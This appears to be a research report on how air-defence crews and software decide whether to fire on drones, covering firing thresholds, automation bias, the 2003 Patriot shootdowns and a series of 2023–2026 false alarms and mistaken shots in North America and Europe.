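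Nobody can measure precisely how bad it is to hit a harmless object or to miss a threat, and governments and commanders, not engineers, should decide how to value a life. But any fixed threshold for firing implies a ratio between the two errors. If software recommends firing once the probability that an object is a threat reaches 0.9, that threshold implies that hitting a harmless object is nine times as bad as missing a threat, whether or not anyone chose that ratio deliberately.

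### Debris, scarce interceptors and the option of waiting

The simple rule assumes that a shot costs nothing if the target is a real threat. In practice, wreckage falls on whatever is below, and the defender has one interceptor fewer for the next drone. If every shot costs D and the weapon hits with probability k, the threshold becomes

p > (C_F + D/k) / (C_F + C_M)

In the fuel depot example, a shot that costs 0.5 and always hits raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3. If the shot hits only half the time, the threshold rises to 0.4. When a shot costs more than the damage it would prevent, the threshold exceeds 1, so the defender should hold fire even when certain that the target is hostile. This can happen when the only available weapon is an expensive missile and the target is an unarmed decoy.

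Waiting is a third option. Suppose the probability of a threat is 0.5, the losses are again 1 for firing on a harmless aircraft and 4 for letting a threat through, and a camera could identify the aircraft in a few seconds. Firing now has an expected loss of 0.5. If the delay gives a real threat an extra chance q of getting through, waiting has an expected loss of 0.5 × q × 4, or 2q. Waiting is therefore better when q is below 25%, although under the simple rule the operator would fire.

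Jamming usually does less harm than shooting, so it has a lower threshold. If the damage from jamming a harmless drone is rated 0.1 instead of 1, the threshold falls to about 0.02. But jamming can also disrupt friendly radios, and it doesn't work on fibre-optic drones.

Legal duties don't fit into the formula. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds most countries, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A commander can't avoid that duty by giving civilian lives little weight in the formula.

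### The time budget

A Shahed-136 flying at 51 metres per second reaches a base 3 km away in about 59 seconds. A drone flying at 20 metres per second takes 150 seconds. The table is based on the assumption that the defender must hit the drone at least 500 metres from the base.

| Step | Drone at 51 m/s | Drone at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cover 3 km | 59 s | 150 s |
| Forming a track | −4 s | −4 s |
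| Classification | −10 s | −10 s |
| Aiming and weapon flight | −10 s | −10 s |
| Last 500 metres | −10 s | −25 s |
| Left for identification and approval | 25 s | 101 s |

A 30-second call to headquarters would take longer than the time available against the faster drone. If five such drones arrived together and one person had to approve every shot, that person would have five seconds for each decision, and less if some of the time had to be kept for a second shot.

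Detecting the drone at 6 km instead of 3 km would increase the time for identification and approval from 25 to 84 seconds, because the other steps would take no longer. Even instant classification would add only ten seconds. Earlier detection therefore gives people more time to judge than faster software does, although software may still be the only way to handle many drones at once.

### Rules of engagement and authority to fire

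During an attack, crews check conditions set by the rules of engagement rather than calculating the consequences of each choice. Two of the most important conditions are hostile act and hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force, such as a drone dropping a grenade. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, which the crew has to infer from behaviour such as flying straight at a runway.

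Commanders also issue weapons control orders, which can change with the situation:

| Order | When a crew may fire |
|---|---|
| Weapons free | At any aircraft not identified as friendly |
| Weapons tight | Only at aircraft identified as hostile |
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a direct order |

A friendly drone without a transponder is in much more danger under "weapons free", when the crew may fire at anything not identified as friendly, than under "weapons tight", when the crew needs positive evidence that the target is hostile.

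The authority to fire may rest with the crew, its battalion or a regional headquarters. A headquarters usually has a wider view of the airspace and can check flight plans, but asking it takes time. Crews therefore normally keep the right to defend themselves without asking. This can lead a crew to shoot down a friendly aircraft if software mistakes it for a missile heading towards them.

### Alarm fatigue, over-reliance and distrust

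In a manual engagement, the operator selects a track, checks its classification and IFF reply, and compares its route with known flights and corridors. The operator then obtains permission, assigns a weapon, fires and watches the result. Automation can do most of this work and leave the operator to approve a recommendation. The job then becomes monitoring, which people do poorly for long periods.

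Operators learn to ignore a system that often gives false alarms, a problem known as alarm fatigue. At a site with 240 false alarms and one real drone a day, an operator who dismissed every alarm would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss every drone.

Long quiet periods also dull attention. After the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, the US Army's air-defence commander, Major General Michael Vane, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". John Hawley recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Vane's question about how to keep crews vigilant led the Army to study the human causes of the shootdowns. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked on Patriot for more than two decades.

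Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's output. An operator may act on a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Better software can make these errors more likely, because an operator who has seen many correct labels has little reason to check the next one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

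The opposite error is to reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues cite Iran Air flight 655, an airliner that the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. They write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew rejected the identification. The Navy's inquiry supports a narrower claim, that the ship's data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending. In either account, more trust in the system's data could have prevented the shootdown.

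### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

Patriot missile units shot down two friendly jets during the invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot system fires only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, Patriot's designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in much busier airspace, where friendly aircraft fly among the targets.

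The first shootdown took place at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003. A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's radar display marked it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an IFF query, got no reply, and fired.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. Several of them removed a check that could have saved the aircraft:

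- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's encrypted IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit instruments did not show.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace.
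- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms.

The British board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been risky, because a real missile could have killed them. But the crew did not know how broad the software's criteria were, so they could not judge how likely the label was to be wrong.

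US Central Command emphasised the failed transponder. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but considered them too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified.

After this incident, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. The units' software stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April a ballistic missile track appeared on the display, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare. But because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile destroyed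 a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Accounts differ on what the software got wrong. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley wrote that the system had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. In 2017 he wrote instead that electromagnetic interference had created a false track, and that the Patriot missile found the F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent target. If the later account is right, a better classifier for aircraft might not have helped, because the track did not come from an aircraft. A military investigation traced the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries, according to a Washington Post article reprinted in the AI Incident Database. An Army board also recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement. Hawley considered that unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained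 them to do.

According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, Patriot's largely automatic operation would be necessary under heavy missile attack but did not suit the war in which it was used. Over 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. It mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties, but those two shootdowns made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US units.

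The Army had some warning. In 1992, Hawley had advised against relying on the automatic mode, and earlier operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. Later software did not fully fix the problem, and training did not cover it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to follow aircraft. Hawley has an interest in showing that his warnings were right, but the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and recommended giving them more control.

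The Patriot software used criteria programmed by engineers, so these incidents are evidence about automation in general rather than machine learning. A learned classifier would create the same problem for a crew with one minute to decide and no independent view of the target. It might also be harder to check, because nobody could read its criteria from a list.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force removed the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission, so the change effectively took Patriot out of use. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction was never tested. The Army later taught crews to question the system's labels and added checks before firing. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training was still too short and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not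 follow the planned scenario.

### Experiments on AI advice

There is little experimental evidence from real air-defence crews. The closest studies asked people to identify pictures of aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. In each of ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a supposed AI or human analyst then gave them advice, which could be wrong, and they were allowed to change their answer.

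Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from the AI, harder rounds raised that rate by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by 1.7 points. People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. Their predicted chance of changing an answer peaked at 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least AI background and 16% for those with the most. These effects are small, and a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since some of the advice was correct.

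In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
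| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% range for that estimate | 4.4–12.1% | 15.0–21.3% |

The last two rows adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an error by following the AI. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whereas the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

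It isn't clear that military training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers, took the test three years after the public and were much better at the task. The public's practice score was close to chance, so many of them had little reason to trust their own answers.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of these rounds and the public in 45.1%. Those figures probably overstate distrust. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 rounds, roughly the total number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice, so it seems to include people who were already right and had no reason to switch. The researchers caution that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

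Studies outside air defence suggest that effort and expertise affect how much people over-rely on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work or when they already had a favourable view of AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated advice, and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine found bias under similar conditions, but their evidence for it was much weaker.

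An air-defence crew is expert at its task, which should help. But the aircraft experiments did not involve real danger, long shifts or a screen full of tracks. The advice was also wrong about half the time, whereas a fielded system might be wrong only once in hundreds of recommendations. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how a tired crew would respond to a rare error by a system that is usually right.

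### Whether a person in the decision ensures judgement

Many military policies require a person to approve or supervise the use of force. The Patriot shootdowns show that this requirement is not enough by itself. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire, but almost everything they knew about the target came from the system that had misclassified it. In the second shootdown, a person who did not intend to fire gave the order that led to the launch. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, and that developers have claimed "positive human control" when there was little more than a person at the console. *Meaning-less Human Control* examines the same problem in several air-defence systems, including Patriot.

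Some evidence supports the usual reply that better training, more time and better displays can make human control real. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), people who received information about the task's surroundings performed better and relied less on a mistaken AI, without much extra work. The information also made them more confident in their own ability, which could be harmful if the information were wrong. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University study that compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their training and procedures can strengthen or reduce automation bias. It also warns that accidents remain possible even when efforts to reduce that bias succeed.

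Hawley recommends long-term training that teaches crews the system can fail and gives them difficult cases. But simulators can't reproduce every extreme situation, and Army personnel rotate out of these jobs before they become truly proficient. He doubts that people can reliably supervise a complex automated weapon at all. Yet he doesn't want to abandon automation, because a mass missile attack could overwhelm a crew that insisted on checking every target.

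Some of the conditions necessary for meaningful oversight also depend on choices made long before a crew uses the system. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by a US advocacy group, argues that these conditions are largely fixed once a system enters service, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. For example, a crew can't compare a label with a camera image if the console doesn't show the image, and training can't give the crew another 30 seconds when only 25 are available.

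Bayes' rule can measure how much evidence the operator's approval adds. Suppose operators approve 95% of correct "hostile" labels and 90% of wrong ones. Their approval then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so it is almost no evidence that the target is hostile. If an independent camera and a list of known flights let them reject 80% of the wrong labels while still approving 95% of the correct ones, the ratio rises to 0.95/0.20, or about 4.8.

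Armed forces could measure these rates by planting wrong labels in exercises. The errors would have to be as rare as in real use, or operators would learn to expect them. With one planted error in every 200 recommendations, 30 errors would require 6,000 recommendations. That would take 50 hours at the console at a rate of one recommendation every 30 seconds.

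## False alarms and mistaken shots in peacetime

In peacetime nearly every unidentified object over a country is harmless, and a wrong guess can close an airport or endanger a passenger aircraft. Between 2023 and 2026, authorities in four NATO countries closed airspace or opened fire because of objects that proved harmless or that nobody could identify with certainty. There is no public evidence that AI caused any of these errors.

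### Three objects over North America, February 2023

On 4 February 2023 a US fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon off South Carolina after it had crossed the continent. General Glen VanHerck, then commander of NORAD, admitted that his command had failed to detect earlier Chinese balloons. His staff then widened what he called the radars' velocity gates, which had been filtering out slow objects, so that operators could see slower and smaller ones. Similar speed filters can hide slow drones from air-defence radars.

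Between 10 and 12 February, US fighters shot down one object off northern Alaska, one over the Yukon in Canada and one over Lake Huron. Pilots had inspected the objects but struggled to identify them. The one over Lake Huron looked octagonal, with strings hanging from it. President Biden approved the shootdowns, and the Canadian prime minister also ordered the one over the Yukon. One reason officials gave was the danger to airliners, since the objects were drifting at about 6,000 to 12,000 metres. The fighters fired missiles that cost more than $400,000 each, and one missile missed.

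On 16 February Biden said that the three objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. A balloon club in Illinois had lost contact with a small balloon off Alaska on 10 February, and a forecast put it over the Yukon the next day. The authorities ended their main searches within about a week, and no public evidence establishes what all three objects were.

There were probably no more objects in the sky that week than usual. Weather services worldwide release roughly 1,800 balloons a day, and most had never concerned NORAD because its filters removed slow objects. Better classification might not have prevented the shots. The Chinese aircraft was also a balloon, so identifying the new objects as balloons would not have shown who owned them or what they were doing. Launch records, or the position signals that some hobby balloons transmit, could have provided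 some of that information. Officials described radar settings that people had changed by hand, and did not mention machine learning.

### The alarm at Copenhagen Airport, September 2025

On the evening of 22 September 2025, an airport employee in Copenhagen reported two large drones with bright white lights, and within minutes the airspace was open only to emergency landings. She later described one object as about 1.5 metres square with a propeller at each corner, and the other as smaller, white and faster. She had never seen a real drone before, according to sUAS News' *The Drone That Wasn’t*, which summarises an investigation by the Danish outlet Frihedsbrevet.

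Police interviewed her four times and had experts examine a colleague's phone video. They concluded that the large moving light was a training aeroplane from Roskilde, which had clearance to fly in the area. The small zigzagging object was lens flare, a reflection inside the phone's camera. Later that evening another employee reported a further drone, which turned out to be a police helicopter searching for the first two.

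The second report added almost no evidence, though it seemed to confirm the first, because the employee already expected to see drones and the response to the alarm had put a new light in the sky. Counting the two reports as independent would have been the same mistake as a command post treating its own radar track, sent back to it, as data from a second sensor.

The police conclusion was less definite than Frihedsbrevet's account. On 25 June 2026, after nine months, Chief Police Inspector Søren Thomassen said his force could neither confirm nor rule out drones at the airport. It had no suspects and closed the case, according to The Straits Times' *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (2026). Omni's *Danska drönarlarm varken bekräftade eller avfärdade* (2026) quotes him as saying that witness accounts and a few radar echoes remained unexplained. The training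 plane and the lens flare may therefore explain the video but not everything recorded that night. Still, unexplained echoes are weak evidence of drones, because birds and cars produce many radar echoes too. The people who raised the alarm judged the objects by eye, and these accounts mention no classification software.

### Other sightings in Denmark

More reports followed from airports and military bases. On 27 September, Defence Command Denmark's *Regarding drones over Denmark* confirmed that people had observed drones at several military sites, but it gave no evidence that the objects were drones. The next month, according to DroneXL's *Denmark quietly debunks drone sightings* (2025), the public broadcaster DR reported that the authorities had traced several well-known sightings to ordinary aircraft without telling the public.

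After receiving reports of drones near three airports, police in southern Jutland said in June 2026 that they had found no proof of illegal drone flights affecting security, according to B.T.'s *Politi efter mulige dronehændelser* (2026). That month, however, the armed forces concluded that drones had flown over military sites several times in September 2025, citing soldiers' observations and technical data. Their evaluation used only the defence command's own information, not other authorities' investigations, according to its public summary (Forsvarskommandoen, 2026). The full version is restricted, so outsiders can't check the technical data.

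Centrum.cz reports that four drones circled a Danish navy vessel and that an attempt to jam them failed. The failure does not show whether the objects were drones. They may have been drones with no radio link to jam, or they may have been aeroplane lights or birds, which jamming does not affect.

Denmark had little equipment for checking reported drone sightings. In October 2025, the defence minister told the Danish parliament that the country's ability to detect and bring down drones was far from good enough. An expert at the military academy made a similar point in Militarnyi's *Hybrid War Against Ourselves*, and added that a significant share of the reports concerned conventional aircraft. Denmark ordered its national command software in 2026.

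### The 43 shots at Borris

Six days after the Copenhagen alarm, soldiers fired 43 shots into the air at the Borris training area in western Denmark. They were guarding Ukrainian trainees, and their unit had reported drones there in the preceding days. According to *Las Fuerzas Armadas danesas admiten fallos en un informe*, an AFP report carried by Swissinfo, the army originally said the soldiers had fired at an object 150 to 200 metres above the ground, about ten minutes after a passenger aircraft had passed. The army gave the time as 20:20.

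In the summer of 2026 the Danish broadcaster TV 2 published evidence that the shots came earlier. At 20:09 a local resident had written in a message that someone had just shot at a plane over the camp. He and his wife had seen flashing lights pass over before they heard gunfire. Flight data placed a Dash 8-400, a propeller airliner operated by Norway's Widerøe, over the camp between 20:06 and 20:07 (sUAS News, *‘They just shot at a plane’*, 2026). DR had already reported that the airliner's lights and propeller noise matched the soldiers' description of the drone. Widerøe called the new information disturbing and expected the Danish authorities to respond (Hemmer-Hansen, *Flyselskab reagerer på nye detaljer fra naboer, der hørte skud i dronesagen*, 2026).

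On 1 October 2026, the army corrected its timeline to put the shots between 20:06 and 20:08, while the airliner was crossing the area. The new estimate relies on a soldier's video from 20:06 and a phone call at 20:07:57 that probably came after the shots, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender forkert tidslinje i sag om skud ved passagerfly* (2026). Army staff had made the same estimate before the official account of November 2025 put the shots at 20:20. The revised account doesn't explain why the time changed.

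The army still maintains that the soldiers fired at one or more objects that were "probably" drones, a word from the new account quoted in B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender fejl men afviser skud mod fly* (2026). The soldiers say that they never fired at an aeroplane and were aiming in a completely different direction. Major General Peter Boysen, the head of the army, adds that they could not have hit it. Their ammunition could reach a height of about 1,900 metres, while the airliner flew at 2,100 metres and came no closer than about 2,700 metres. (AFP and sUAS News give its height as 2,800 metres, but an airliner that high could not have come within 2,700 metres.)

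The limited range of the ammunition is good evidence that the airliner was not in danger, but it doesn't show what the soldiers were aiming at. At night, a distant airliner can look like a nearby drone because a light gives little indication of distance. A Dash 8-400 has a wingspan of about 28 metres. Seen from 2,700 metres, it looks as wide as an object at 200 metres with a width of

28 × 200 / 2,700 ≈ 2.1 metres

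If the airliner flew at 130 metres per second, it would appear to cross the sky as fast as a drone 200 metres away flying at about 10 metres per second. Its sound would take nearly eight seconds to reach the soldiers, and the airliner would fly another kilometre in that time, so the lights and the noise could seem to come from different objects.

The corrected timeline eliminates the ten-minute gap, which was the army's best argument against a mix-up. It doesn't prove that a mix-up occurred, because a drone could have been flying near the camp as the airliner passed. The police for central and western Jutland were still investigating in July 2026 and have not publicly concluded what the soldiers shot at. A live display of civil transponder signals would have shown the soldiers that an airliner was overhead, but it couldn't have ruled out a drone. None of the published accounts mentions software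 that identified the target or recommended firing.

### The laser shot near El Paso, February 2026

In February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers fired a laser borrowed from the Pentagon at an object near El Paso, Texas. The weapon was a LOCUST, a 20-kilowatt laser made by the US company AeroVironment. Late on 10 February, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed the airspace above the city. It first announced a ten-day closure but lifted it after nearly eight hours, according to Axios' *Laser weapon that shut down El Paso's skies was LOCUST system*.

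Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a "cartel drone incursion" and said the threat was over. Unnamed officials told several news organisations that the target had been a party balloon. In April, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) reported as fact that the officers had shot down metallised-film (Mylar) balloons. Axios had earlier noted conflicting reports about the target and about whether any drone had crossed the border. The evidence for a balloon is stronger than for a drone, but it comes mainly from anonymous sources.

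A metallised balloon can return a stronger echo than a small drone. At the wavelengths of most drone-detection radars, the radar cross-section of a smooth metal sphere of radius r is about

σ = πr²

Treated as a sphere, a balloon 45 cm across has a radar cross-section of 0.16 square metres, 16 times the 0.01 square metres of a small drone. Detection range grows with the fourth root of the cross-section, so a radar could detect the balloon at twice the distance. Party balloons are usually flatter than a sphere, so the echo would vary as the balloon turned. But a balloon has no rotors or radio link, and it drifts with the wind. Software that compared the track with the wind at that height could have given the officers a reason to look again.

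The officers probably also had a picture of the target, because a laser operator has to follow the target closely, keeping the beam on one spot until it overheats. The company that developed LOCUST says its software helps to track, identify and engage targets, according to Scientific American's *How antidrone lasers work*. But no public account describes how that software labelled the balloon, or whether it used machine learning. A person may have misread the picture without the software contributing to the mistake.

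Better classification could have prevented the shot at the balloon, but the FAA could also have closed the airspace after a shot at a real drone. Axios's sources said that it acted because someone had fired the laser without enough coordination. A beam that misses keeps travelling and can dazzle a pilot, and a shiny surface can scatter it. Near an airport, that risk can outweigh the benefit of stopping an unarmed surveillance drone, even when the operator is certain of the target.

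### The border agency's own drone near Fort Hancock

Two weeks later, on 25 February, soldiers used a LOCUST laser to shoot down a small CBP drone near Fort Hancock, about 80 km southeast of El Paso. In a joint statement, the Pentagon, CBP and the FAA called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it was flying in military airspace, far from populated areas and commercial aircraft. The FAA expanded a flight restriction over the area and kept it in force until 24 June (Altman and Newdick, 2026, *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*).

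Troops shot down a Customs and Border Protection (CBP) drone in Texas after CBP had not coordinated the flight with the military task force on the border, according to DefenseScoop's *Troops downed Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas*. The soldiers correctly identified the object as a drone but were mistaken about whose it was. A more accurate classifier would only have made them more certain that it was a drone. A shared flight schedule would have shown that it belonged to CBP, provided that CBP had entered the flight and the soldiers had checked the schedule before firing.

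The agencies have not explained what made the drone seem threatening, and no public account mentions a recommendation from AI. Politicians from both parties focused on the lack of coordination. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the committee responsible for aviation, said coordination had fallen "far below what should have happened".

### The April 2026 laser agreement

The two incidents led the government to bring forward a safety test. On 7 and 8 March, officials from several agencies tested the Army's version of the laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. According to DefenseScoop, they fired the laser from its maximum effective range at the body of a retired Boeing 767 for several seconds, and defence officials said that it did no damage. They also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to show that the laser would not fire when it detected signals from commercial aircraft.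 At one point the laser shut itself off, which puzzled the testers until they found that it had detected an unrelated aeroplane approaching Albuquerque.

On 10 April the FAA (2026) and the Pentagon announced a safety agreement on the laser. The FAA concluded that, with proper controls, the laser does not pose an undue risk to passenger aircraft, and the Pentagon promised to keep coordinating its use. Neither the FAA nor the military task force that ran the test gave DefenseScoop the text of the agreement, so outsiders can't check what either side has to do before a shot.

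The automatic shut-off addresses the danger to airliners. It would not stop a laser crew from shooting at a balloon, which transmits nothing. It is also unclear from public descriptions how the shut-off would protect a light aircraft whose transponder is off or broken. Preventing the shootdown near Fort Hancock would have required a different safeguard, because the soldiers needed to know about the CBP drone before they aimed at it.

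### The claim of 11 cartel drones

The Army began using the laser in regular border operations in late August. On 4 September 2026, US Northern Command said the laser had shot down 11 drones linked to illegal activity, according to *Lasers down 11 cartel drones along southern border, US military says* (The Straits Times, 2026). The command also said forces had downed more than 300 drones by various means since January, over 100 of them in August. It didn't say where the laser strikes took place, or on which side of the border. *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* (Corpi, 2026) places the first three in the Rio Grande Valley on the night of 25–26 August.

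Mexico's defence secretary, General Ricardo Trevilla, described the drones as unarmed commercial quadcopters that criminal groups, mostly migrant smugglers, use to watch routes and security forces, according to Crónica's *En septiembre, EU ha derribado 11 drones en la frontera con México* (2026). His description makes the American account more plausible, but he did not publish a separate identification of each wreck.

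Reporters have not independently confirmed the 11 shootdowns either. CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* describes a demonstration in which soldiers tracked their own small quadcopter with a camera and a game controller, then brought it down. The damaged drone was still recognisable, so the military could probably document its targets with photographs of the wreckage. CBS's reporters saw no cartel drones. Officers told them that drone activity in the area had fallen by about 75%, but acknowledged that smugglers might have changed their routes.

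Even if all 11 identifications were correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 24%, so 11 shots are too few to show that mistakes are rare. The demonstration suggests that a person finds and follows the target, but the military has not said publicly to what extent software helps identify it.

### Birds over Vilnius, September 2026

On Sunday 13 September 2026, radar operators in Lithuania picked up what looked like a drone near the capital, Vilnius. At 12:59 the authorities warned residents of the city and three surrounding districts of a possible air threat. They also closed Vilnius airport. NATO sent fighters from its air-policing mission, and their crews found a flock of birds. The alert ended at 13:37, according to Daily Baltic's *Fighters identify radar contacts as flock of birds in Lithuania* (2026), which relays reporting by the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT.

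A Lithuanian airport that had closed over suspected drones reopened after a NATO pilot saw that they were birds, according to a Reuters report quoted in Human Events' *Lithuanian authorities close airport, scramble NATO jet when mistaking birds for drones* (2026). Lithuania's National Crisis Management Centre said that birds and drones can look similar in initial radar data. It did not say whether a person or software first judged the track to be a possible drone. A flock is harder to classify than a single bird because the radar may merge many birds into one stronger echo, blurring their separate wingbeats.

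The authorities could hardly have waited for the pilot's report before warning the public. Vilnius is about 30 km from Belarus, a distance a Shahed-136 would cover in ten minutes. The NATO jet came from Šiauliai, about 185 km away. If it took ten minutes to get airborne and then flew at 900 km/h, it would have reached Vilnius after about 22 minutes. Stray military drones had already entered the Baltic states, so an attack or an accident was realistically possible. Nobody fired, and the false alarm caused 38 minutes of disruption.

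A long-range camera or a second radar closer to the birds could have shortened the alert. A better classifier might have prevented it, but stricter settings could also have made the radar more likely to filter out a real drone. Lithuania's trial of Ukrainian acoustic sensors, which began the next month, could eventually provide another check, since birds don't sound like piston engines.

### Classification errors and missing coordination

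| Case | First judgement | Likely explanation | Check that could have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2023 | possible surveillance craft | probably private balloons | launch records and position signals |
| Copenhagen | two drones | training plane and lens flare; some reports unexplained | live flight data and a better camera |
| Borris | drone | drone or airliner, still disputed | live flight data and a recording of the target |
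| El Paso | cartel drone | party balloon, according to unnamed officials | comparison with the wind and a clear image |
| Fort Hancock | threatening drone | CBP's own drone | shared flight schedule |
| Vilnius | possible drone | flock of birds | second sensor closer to the flock |

Better classification would have helped most in Vilnius and El Paso, where the object was probably mistaken for another kind. It could also have helped in Copenhagen, but only if a suitable sensor had covered the area, because a classifier can't correct a report that someone phones in from the ground. It would have made no difference near Fort Hancock. Even a confident label of "balloon" would not have shown who owned the objects over North America in 2023.

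A lack of coordination explains the Fort Hancock shootdown and much of the disruption in El Paso. In Copenhagen, the training plane already had clearance to fly, so the information needed to question the first report existed before the airport closed. At Borris, civil flight data showed the airliner while it was still in the air. Software with simple rules and no machine learning could have compared such data with the reported position and time.

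Those checks work only for aircraft whose operators share their flights or broadcast a position. Party balloons and birds do not appear on any list, so the crews in El Paso and Vilnius would still have depended on their sensors.

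## Weapons that engage drones without approval of each shot

Some weapons can fire without a person approving each shot. Warships have carried such guns since about 1980. Armed forces now want similar weapons for use against drones on land, where many more harmless aircraft fly and a shot that misses can hit people or buildings.

### Three modes of human involvement

*Hands on the Trigger*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes three modes, following the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz.

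| Mode | What the person does | If nobody responds | Role of a "drone" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each shot ("human in the loop") | confirms each target | the weapon holds fire | advice to the operator |
| Supervised autonomy ("human on the loop") | watches and can stop the weapon | the weapon fires | starts the engagement |
| Full autonomy ("human out of the loop") | sets limits and switches the weapon on | the weapon fires | last check before firing |

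The unknown object near the air base scored 0.85 for drone. If a person has to approve the shot, the software can show the operator a doubtful label, because the operator can point a camera at the object first. Under supervised autonomy, the weapon might fire ten seconds after the label appears, and the supervisor has only that long to notice a mistake. A fully autonomous weapon fires if the score exceeds a threshold that someone set beforehand. The fuel depot's threshold of 0.2 would be far too low if a light aircraft flew in.

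Whether a supervisor can stop an attack also depends on the weapon. A heavy machine-gun bullet covers 1 km in less than two seconds, so the supervisor has to stop the gun before it fires. An interceptor drone flying at 300 km/h takes a minute to cover 5 km, so the supervisor can call it off on the way if the radio link works.

Some arrangements fall between the modes. For example, an operator might approve an attack on every drone in a group of ten, while the software determines which tracks belong to the group.

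### The Phalanx gun at sea and on land

Phalanx is a 20 mm gun with its own radars that defends a ship against missiles at close range. Once the crew switch it to automatic, it detects fast incoming objects and fires without further approval, as Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* describes. The software applies fixed rules to an object's distance, speed and course to work out whether it could hit the ship. The gun does not use IFF, so the crew have to keep friendly aircraft out of its way.

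An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses the last 1.5 km, roughly the gun's effective range, in five seconds, which is too little time for a person to assess each target. At sea the rules work fairly well because few harmless objects fly straight at a warship that fast, and most rounds that miss fall into the water.

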